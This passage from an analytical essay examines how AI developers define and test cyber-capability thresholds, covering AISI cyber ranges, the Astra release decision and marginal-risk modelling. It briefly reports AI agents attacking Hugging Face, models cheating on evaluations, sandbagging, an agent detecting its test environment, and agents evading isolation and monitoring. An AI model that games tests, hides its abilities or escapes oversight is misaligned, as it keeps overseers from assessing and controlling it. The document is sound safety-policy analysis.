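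The meaning of "well-protected" also changes as defences change. Meta's second threshold requires the model to exploit a flaw before defenders can find and patch it. The same model might cross the threshold while maintainers are slow and fall back below it once they have better tools. This is a sensible way to describe danger, but applying it requires measuring how quickly defenders can find and patch flaws, as well as testing the model.

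The wording of a capability threshold can be only loosely connected to the harm it is meant to prevent, as two OpenAI documents show. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses the company's legal duties, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The financial amounts differ more than a hundredfold, yet the upper two cyber tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework* repeat the *Preparedness Framework*'s High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. Since the same descriptions of capability are used for such different amounts of harm, it seems unlikely that OpenAI derived them from either.

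Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while the understanding of these risks is still developing. Exact thresholds can also go out of date, as happened when a model completed every task in Cybench. But the result of applying a vague threshold depends on who interprets it, and for now that is the company. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, executives accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the latest changes to that framework but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

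### Three models that test the wording

Suppose first that a model can find thousands of minor flaws a week in widely used software, at a dollar each, and exploit them, but no single flaw gives an attacker control of anything important. The model would not reach Amazon's threshold, which requires high-value vulnerabilities, or Meta's second threshold, which requires critical ones. It would also not reach OpenAI's Critical level, which requires exploits of every severity. But attackers often combine small flaws, using one to get a foothold and another to gain more privileges. If the model could combine enough of them to take over a well-protected company, it would meet Meta's first threshold.

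OpenAI's High level fits this model better than most, because it concerns scale and requires only that vulnerabilities be "operationally relevant". Google DeepMind's threshold could also apply if the company added up the expected harm from many small attacks. Microsoft's levels leave a gap between Medium, which covers simple assistance, and High, which requires attacks that are highly disruptive or destructive.

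A model that is useless to novices but makes an expert exploit writer five times as fast would not meet Amazon's threshold. It would also miss Meta's first two, which require automation, and Microsoft's High level, which concerns attackers of low to medium skill. Under Microsoft's framework, it could go straight from Medium to Critical if it enabled well-resourced experts to attack hardened targets in novel ways. If it only made them faster at what they already did, it might stay at Medium. Anthropic's January wording would cover it most easily, because a model only has to "significantly enhance" a sophisticated attack.

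Whether OpenAI's High level applies depends on how the word "automating" is read. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, objects that the level requires automation, because models might give people an enormous boost before they automate anything. But the level covers models that remove bottlenecks "including by" automating operations, which can be read as making automation only one example. A company could choose the narrower reading if it wanted to release the model, or the broader one if it was cautious.

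The same critique considers the stakes fairly low for models accessed through a company's servers, because the company would probably notice small-scale misuse before anyone attempted it on a large scale, and could then withdraw the model. This is plausible for criminals who start small, but less reassuring for a patient state group.

The third model finds serious flaws in operating systems and hospital software but cannot write an exploit for any of them. It falls below the zero-day thresholds of Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, which all require a model to both discover and exploit flaws. This may well be the right result, because maintainers can repair a flaw without a finished exploit, and a model that only finds flaws gives them a head start.

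The head start disappears if the attacker can get the exploit elsewhere. A capable criminal group could write it, buy it, or give the description of the flaw to a second model that is good at writing exploits but poor at finding flaws. Together, the two models would exceed a threshold that neither exceeds alone. Google DeepMind's wording could cover this case because it concerns the harm attackers could do with the model's help, even if the model doesn't perform every step, but the developer would still need to think of the combination before attackers did.

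### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

OpenAI's models crossed two thresholds in 2026, so the company's written rules can be compared with what it did. Its models' scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking puzzle in which the solver must recover a hidden piece of text, had already risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach High.

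OpenAI first treated a model as having reached the threshold at launch with GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). It did so as a precaution, without finding that the model had definitely reached the threshold. In its legal framework, OpenAI describes this as its practice when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold.

The High level brings four requirements:

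- security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard, to protect the model itself
- safeguards against misuse, at the same standard, before the company releases the model externally
- safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company
- contributions to better policies and tools for cyberdefence

The third requirement exists because a model that is good at hacking also endangers the company that owns it. OpenAI reasons that a model that can act alone for long periods and get past its isolation and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. This concern is no longer theoretical, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

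On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capability in an unreleased model called Astra. Tarre (2026) noted in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* that earlier OpenAI models had reached only High and that, according to OpenAI, Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack.

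Unlike High, the Critical threshold requires safeguards during development, regardless of plans for release. OpenAI had not yet specified these safeguards in its 2025 framework, but it promised that if a model reached Critical, it would halt further development until it had done so.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes work on stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) aimed at deployment, and it kept its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it formally designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cyber. *Path to Astra* (2026) gives these details. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model to a limited set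 of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests and that OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

OpenAI began the rollout 27 days after saying it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. This does not prove that OpenAI broke its rule, because the rule required a halt only until the company had specified its Critical standards. But the pauses it announced covered only particular kinds of training, which is narrower than "further development" suggests, and OpenAI itself decided what standards would end the halt. Because of the threshold, the company lost weeks of training on its most valuable models and the public received a more restricted product, but the threshold did not prevent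 the model's release.

### Benefit and the decision to release

Critics object that capability thresholds ignore how a model could help defenders, and Astra is an example. A model that can find zero-days in hardened systems could also help the makers of those systems fix the flaws. The thresholds in the table cover only what attackers might do, so a company could heavily restrict a model that protects more hospitals than it endangers.

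A common view is that crossing a capability threshold does not decide whether a model can be released. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two kinds of threshold. When a model crosses an "enabling capability threshold", the developer should examine it more closely and prepare safeguards. "Acceptable training or deployment thresholds" determine whether the developer may proceed with those safeguards in place. That decision depends on how well the safeguards work and how well society could cope with an attack.

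After a model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for cyber capabilities, the company considers the strength of its mitigations, the size of the release, what other public models can already do, and how often people have attempted cyber misuse. It also requires a safety case, a written argument that the risk is now acceptable. Microsoft goes further and requires its staff to argue that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

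Google DeepMind also considers defensive benefits when recommending how securely developers should store such a model. It acknowledges that well-resourced states might want to steal one, but recommends protection designed mainly against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It reasons that automated defence and adaptation by society could offset some of the harm from a theft, so stricter security is probably not worth the burden it would place on innovation.

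Capability thresholds are easier to defend when crossing them leads only to a review. They are harder to defend at OpenAI's Critical level, where the rule is to halt development before anybody has compared benefits with risks. Even a review makes defenders wait for the model, and the safeguards may then refuse their requests.

Still, there is a good reason for the first step to assess only what a model can do and leave out its benefits. Cyber capability is dual-use, so a developer that counted benefits could claim that they had grown as much as the danger each time, and conclude that no model had ever crossed the threshold. Leaving them out makes it harder for a company eager to release a model to argue its way out of the review.

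## Evidence that a model has crossed a threshold

To apply a capability threshold, a developer has to infer from tests what a model can do. Most of the evidence comes from knowledge questions, hacking puzzles, simulated networks, probing by experts, and trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model. The methods that are easiest to run differ greatly from a real attack, and the more realistic ones take longer, so they have produced few results.

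### What each method measures

In a knowledge test, a model answers hundreds of automatically scored questions. AISI describes such tests as a common way to assess capabilities quickly. A high score means the model can explain, for example, how attackers move from one machine to the next. Carrying out such an attack is harder because it takes a long series of decisions, each of which depends on how the network responded to the previous one.

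In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to act to recover hidden text, and scoring leaves little room for opinion because it either succeeds or doesn't. The AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its tasks by the expertise they require, from that of a data analyst who knows little about security to that of a specialist. Models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model had a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

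These puzzles test skills in isolation, and the player knows there is a weakness to find. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists other limits, including poor realism and little representation of defenders' monitoring, that led AISI to build its own cyber ranges.

A range is a simulated network in which the model has to plan an attack, link many steps and recover when one fails. It tests the ability to work through an unfamiliar network, which the hospital gang lacked. But a model that gets stuck early never reaches the later steps, so a failure can be hard to interpret. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's range for industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the result gave almost no evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

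Experts can also probe a model directly, changing the instructions and tools as they go and following up on surprising results. They may find abilities that no fixed test covers, and they can read the record of a run to check whether the model solved a task as intended. This work is hard for others to repeat exactly, and an expert who finds nothing may have prompted the model poorly.

### Few trials with people

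A controlled trial compares how participants given the model and participants with only their usual tools perform on the same task. This is the most direct way to measure uplift, which many of the companies' thresholds refer to. There is little public evidence of this kind in cybersecurity. AISI's latest range tests did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

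A contest between people and AI compares an AI with a hacker, so it can't replace a test of how much better an unskilled hacker becomes with an AI's help. In April 2025 the training company Hack The Box set AI teams against 403 human teams. The AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, about as well as the human teams, but did far worse on the final multi-step challenges. These are the company's own figures, reported in Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), and the models tested are now old.

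Trials can also miss a model's effect when success is rare. Suppose 2% of novices could break into a hospital network unaided and 6% could with a model. That threefold increase would be serious, but a trial with 50 people in each group would, on average, produce one success without the model and three with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers can get more information by scoring partial progress or time saved, though they then have to argue that getting further in the exercise means more completed attacks.

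If a model can carry out an attack when given only a one-sentence goal, the operator's skill matters less, so tests of the model alone provide indirect evidence of what novices could do with it. Most published evidence comes from such tests.

### How fast the tasks have grown

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* summarises capture-the-flag results as a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need, which AISI measured by timing experts on over a third of the tasks and using experts' estimates for the rest. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI fitted an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date.

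In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, the slower rate would multiply the horizon by about 2.8 and the faster one by about 5.9. Leaving out any single model kept the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks in general imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, so the pace doesn't seem to be specific to AISI's tasks.

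Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, or nearly two years at 4.7 months each. But Mythos Preview came out just over six months after Sonnet 4.5 and completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to measure a horizon of that length, and AISI had timed people on only a few of them. The longest takes 12 hours, so AISI can't tell from this suite where the model's reliability would start to fall.

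The token limit also lowers the scores. AISI keeps the limit so it can compare models over time, and because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. The doubling times are therefore better evidence of the rate of progress than of what an attacker with a larger budget could do today.

### "The Last Ones" and "Zero Energy"

"The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps across all 10. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts.

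The rise from three successes in ten attempts to six in ten is weak evidence by itself. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. A real improvement is more likely because the newer version completed Cooling Tower. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones, and according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took GPT-5.5's results as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

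The Last Ones is an easy target in some respects. The attacker already has access to the network, which is small and weakly defended. No one monitors the network, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended systems of this kind, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

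AISI built Zero Energy to be harder. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for corporate, management and research systems. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security. AISI deliberately left no route into the network for the models to find. It gave the models only their objective, which was to take control of the Windows systems in the research section.

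| Range | Reported | Model | Runs solved | Median time and cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
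| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced these last results on 1 December. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The widely reported figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost is less than a tenth of the cost of a day of a specialist's time in the Google survey described earlier.

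Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would manage this about one time in twenty. But the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so the difference may partly reflect the test's limits.

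How the Astra models succeeded matters as much as how many times they succeeded. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier cyber ranges.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions.
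- The network was a simulation with automated endpoint protection (software that looks for malicious activity on each machine), but no security team or AI system responded to the attack.
- AISI turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they didn't work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking in from outside.

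Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI called the effect of the router mistake "a position of assumed compromise". The models had no login credentials and still had to take over the research systems. But the test provides little evidence of how well they would get into a network from outside, a step at which real attacks often fail.

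AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical. Zero Energy addresses only one of OpenAI's two routes to that level, the novel attack from a high-level goal. It did not test the other, the zero-day route. The target was hardened by most ordinary standards, but nobody defended it.

### From a test score to a hospital

Suppose a developer sees the Zero Energy results and concludes that the five criminals in the earlier example could now shut down a hospital network. That inference needs at least four premises:

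1. The score reflects what the model can really do.
2. The model can do the same on the hospitals' network.
3. The gang can get the model to do it for them.
4. The break-in leads to the harm in the threat model.

A score can be too high because the model cheated. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the hidden text gets credit for a skill it may not have, although hackers also look for unintended ways in. A score can also be too low if the evaluator allows too few tokens, gives the agent poor tools, or if the model holds back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging. In another experiment, an agent inside a sealed test environment worked out which organisation was running it. An agent that can do this might behave differently when it is being tested.

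Real networks are harder to attack than the simulation in some ways and easier in others. A security team might notice the attack within minutes and cut off the infected machines. Most organisations also rely on cloud services, which Zero Energy lacked. But Zero Energy also had no employees to trick and no forgotten old servers, which can make real networks easier to attack. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that the results do not prove that AI can compromise any hardened organisation or provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine also reports him as saying that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. The simulation's lack of defenders matters less for hospitals that patch late and have nobody watching the network at night than it would for a bank.

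The weakest part of the inference, for now, is the gang's access to the model. The gang would have to get past the safeguards that AISI had switched off, connect the model to suitable tools and find a way into the network. But people can also steer an agent when it gets stuck, and AISI thinks that such guidance could improve on its results. A model that fails alone might therefore succeed with a mediocre hacker's help, which a test of the model by itself would miss.

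The models in Zero Energy finished when they recovered an administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password). The gang would still have to lock the records and defeat the backups, and the hospitals might recover in a day. The test result therefore overestimates the harm from one attack, though it could underestimate the harm from many. Suppose defenders and unfamiliar systems cut the success rate from 100% to 2%, and each attempt costs $168. A hundred attempts would cost $16,800 and shut down two hospital networks on average. The 2% is invented, and failed attempts might cost more and alert the defenders, but attempts this cheap could cause serious harm even at a low success rate.

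Because the errors run in both directions, a developer can't correct for them by discounting the score by a standard amount. It has to examine each premise for the particular attacker and target. For these hospitals, Zero Energy makes it quite plausible that an agent could take over the network once inside, but it leaves the gang's ability to get inside mostly untested.

### Why several tests can be better than one

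The Frontier Model Forum recommends accumulating evidence from several methods, which have different weaknesses. A model may have memorised the answer to a puzzle, but it can't have memorised a new cyber range. However, a series of puzzles can reveal skills that a model has no chance to use in a range if it gets stuck at the start.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has crossed a threshold, and it runs a test that 90% of models above the threshold would pass but only 30% of models below it would. If the model passes, the probability rises to 43%. Passing a second test with the same accuracy but independent errors raises it to 69%. If the second test instead has the same blind spot, so that any model that passes one test passes both, the probability stays at 43%. Similarly, a developer that tests its model on ten cyber ranges without defenders may learn little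 more about how it would fare against a security team than if it had used one.

A test is saturated when every leading model passes it. Models above and below the threshold then do equally well, so passing the test doesn't change the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, and neither does passing more tests like it. Cybench is saturated, and AISI's narrow tasks nearly are. Zero Energy took five months to build, about as long as the horizon had been taking to double, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

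Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking ability, runs a harder test called FrontierCyber on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15%, 17% and none, respectively. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. This weakens any argument that a model must be safe because it cannot solve the Elite challenges.

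Saturation mainly weakens the case that a model is below a threshold. Failure on an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability, and developers have relied on such failures to argue that a model needs no extra safeguards. Once models pass these tests, developers can no longer make that argument, even though a perfect score doesn't prove that a model could carry out a real attack. A developer can then say only that it cannot rule out the capability, as OpenAI did before it rated Astra Critical. The developer can either treat the model as having crossed the threshold or wait for harder tests.

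AISI is working on some of these. It plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, and the next version of Zero Energy will have one starting point outside the network and another inside. If a model succeeds only from the inside, evaluators will know that getting in is still the bottleneck.

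## The risk a model adds to what attackers already have

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what people could already do with other available tools. Suppose a developer's tests show that its AI model could help the hospital gang write working ransomware. If the gang can already download a free model that helps just as much, withholding the new one would do little to protect the hospitals. Most large developers now refer to marginal risk in their frontier AI frameworks. Its estimated size depends heavily on which other tools the developer counts.

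### From uplift to expected harm

If a gang succeeds in 5% of its attacks on its own and 8% with a model's help, the model has given it uplift. Risk also depends on how many such gangs exist, how often they attack and how much harm a successful attack does. Total risk is all the harm we should expect, whatever its cause. Marginal risk is the total risk with the model minus the total risk without it.

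A simple formula gives each total:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 gangs each attack four hospital networks a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $2 million of damage with each success. That makes 200 attempts, ten successes and $20 million of expected harm a year. A developer then releases a model that draws in ten more gangs, raises each gang's attempts to six a year and increases the success rate to 8%. Expected harm becomes 60 × 6 × 8% × $2 million, or $57.6 million a year, so the model's marginal risk is $37.6 million a year. Each of the three increases is modest, but the harm nearly triples because they multiply (1.2 × 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.88).

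Suppose instead that a rival's model, almost as good, was freely available before the release. With it, 58 gangs already made 5.5 attempts each and succeeded 7.5% of the time, which comes to $47.85 million. The new model would then add only $9.75 million.

| Invented example | No AI | Free rival only | New model available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 58 | 60 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 4 | 5.5 | 6 |
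| Chance of success | 5% | 7.5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $2m | $2m | $2m |
| Expected yearly harm | $20m | $47.85m | $57.6m |

The new model's capability and the hospitals' $57.6 million loss are the same in both calculations. The $37.6 million is how much more the hospitals lose than they would in a world without AI, and the $9.75 million is how much of the loss this developer could prevent by holding its model back.

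Koessler and colleagues think limits on cyber risk should usually refer to marginal risk, because people attacked computers long before AI and a limit on total risk would include that older harm. They also think developers should state the increase as an amount rather than a percentage. The new model raises harm by 20% over the free rival, an increase of under $10 million here, but a 20% rise in a kind of fraud that costs $10 billion a year would be $2 billion.

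### SaferAI's estimates of the four factors

SaferAI, whose risk management framework turns harm into measurable indicators, has tried to replace invented numbers like these with estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., December 2025) sets out a six-step method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

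The analysts first chose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. They graded attackers on a scale from amateurs with budgets of up to $1,000 to the top units of leading states. They kept combinations that were realistic, common in the past and likely to benefit from AI, and dropped near-duplicates, which left nine scenarios. In one, an amateur diverts a company's invoice payments. In another, a ransomware group of about ten people attacks small firms. In the most ambitious, state teams black out part of an electricity grid or steal weapons designs.

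They then split each scenario into the four factors of the formula. The attacker has to complete every necessary step, so the chance of success is itself a product. Murray and colleagues took the steps from ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods, and estimated the chance of each one given success at the step before. Small improvements across the steps compound quickly. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 55% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 5% of the time. If each step's chance rises to 60%, the figure for the whole attack rises to almost 8%, which accounts for the whole rise in the hospital example.

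In the third step, the analysts set a baseline for a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI. They used law enforcement records, security firms' reports and case studies, mostly from a period when few attackers used AI, and a specialist reviewed each scenario. This data is rather poor because attackers don't publish their failures and many victims keep quiet to protect their reputations.

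Next, the analysts chose two tests whose scores would represent a model's ability. These were Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. Neither measures how well a model deceives people, although several of the scenarios start with phishing.

The fifth step connected the scores to the factors. For ransomware against small firms, nine security experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their answers and then estimated again. Ten factors and five levels of difficulty meant 50 sets of estimates per person in each round, and SaferAI had to approach 43 experts to find nine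 who would do it. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates. It picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. The resulting spread of possible yearly losses shows both what the experts expected on average and how unsure they were.

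### What the simulation found

With the best models of autumn 2025, expected harm was above the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was in the amateur invoice fraud scenario. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

Estimated harm rose much further when the analysts assumed that attackers had a model able to solve every task in both tests. Mythos has since solved every task in one of the two, Cybench.

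Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. If a baseline includes a few extremely costly attacks and the new estimates leave them out, the average falls even if the typical attack is just as bad. Some of the apparent reduction therefore comes from how SaferAI collected the estimates.

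SaferAI could compare human and simulated experts only on ransomware against small firms. The two groups agreed closely on probabilities, differing by less than 6% on average. The simulated experts often gave lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers, by as much as 70%, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large. Because eight scenarios rely on simulated experts, the published increases may well be too low. However, the human experts were only nine volunteers, which makes them a weak check, and one gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline.

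Errors in the factors multiply together. If each of the four numbers behind the $57.6 million could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the true figure could lie anywhere between $3.6 million and $922 million. Ratios between totals are more reliable than the totals themselves. If a successful attack causes $1 million in harm, half the assumed amount, every total in the table halves, but harm with the new model is still 2.88 times the harm without AI. The increase in dollars also halves, so a developer that follows Koessler and colleagues' advice to state the increase as an amount loses some of this advantage.

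Murray and colleagues' estimates could be too high or too low. They assumed that attackers can use a model's full abilities without safeguards, which raises the estimates, and they left out improvements that defenders might make in response. But experts may give too little weight to rare disasters when they estimate an average, which would lower the estimates. The scenarios also measure harm in dollars, so a cancelled hospital operation counts only as a financial cost.

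They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which is clearly right given that two groups of estimators disagreed tenfold. I would still rather have the numbers than the word "significant", which appears in many capability thresholds, because numbers make it easier to find where two experts disagree. A critic can object that an estimate of 60 gangs is too high. A prediction of a tenfold rise in damage can also turn out to be false, as Murray and colleagues point out in their account of the method. It would be much harder to show that a prediction of "significant" uplift was false.

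### How soon a free model catches up

Some open-weight models are real counterparts to the free rival in the hospital example. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. AISI tested an open-weight model, found the closed model that had performed about as well, and counted the months between their releases. The leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

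GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on AISI's short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but on the cyber ranges it matched the older Opus 4.5, released the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On "The Last Ones", it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not a leading cyber model even then. The lag may therefore be longer for the sustained attacks the hospital gang needs help with, although AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

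The gap in ability that a lag of several months represents depends on how fast models are improving. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed models can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then jumped ahead of that trend, and AISI says its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, performed significantly below the most recent frontier models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it still beat GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits.

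The risk a model adds depends on its price as well as its ability. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A gang could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, so a weaker model may add more harm than you would expect from its test scores. The attackers whom the NCSC observed in late 2026 were already using cheap open models.

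Marginal risk also changes over time because of the lag. If the developer in the example releases its model six months before the free rival appears, the release adds harm at a rate of $37.6 million a year until then and $9.75 million a year afterwards, or about $23.7 million in the first year. Holding the model back would give the hospitals six months of lower risk, which is worthwhile if they use the time to install their patches.

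### When every release looks harmless

Suppose every developer releases a model only if it raises expected harm by no more than 20% over the best model already available. If expected harm starts at $20 million and each release adds the full 20%, it reaches $124 million after ten releases and $767 million after twenty, without any developer breaking the rule. Limiting each release to an extra $10 million would slow the growth, but expected harm could still reach $220 million after twenty releases.

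*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to using existing models as the baseline, warning that the practice could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. It calls it a slippery slope for a developer to justify each open-weight release by comparing it with its last one.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that, as of October 2025, at least six companies referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models when assessing marginal risk. OpenAI's policy allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI had to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm.

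There is a reasonable case for this, because if the gang can use the rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model inconvenience honest customers and may not protect any hospitals. But Williams and colleagues point out that this argument holds only if the gang knows about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gains nothing from using both. The last condition is the most doubtful, because two models can have complementary skills. The company also has to judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards from outside, and developers already have trouble assessing their own.

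European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones. Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the state of the art. Ziosi and colleagues mention it as a precedent for marginal risk, but it works quite differently from the rule above. Because a new railway must match the best existing system, safety cannot get a little worse each time, as it can when a developer compares itself with its least careful rival.

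Even accurate estimates can mislead when several companies contribute to the same harm. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who developed cancer after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine, but some courts hold all the owners liable.

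A commenter on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* (2026) starts a similar calculation with three AI developers and an independent 80% probability for each. If that is each developer's chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does so is 99.2%. If one developer stops, it falls only to 96%. Each can therefore claim a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points, and these add up to less than a tenth of the total risk. The post objects that marginal risk "justifies unacceptable risk-taking". That is a fair complaint about treating a small marginal risk as permission, but 3.2 points is still the right figure for a developer deciding alone, though not for a government that could stop all three.

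### A fixed baseline or a cap on the total

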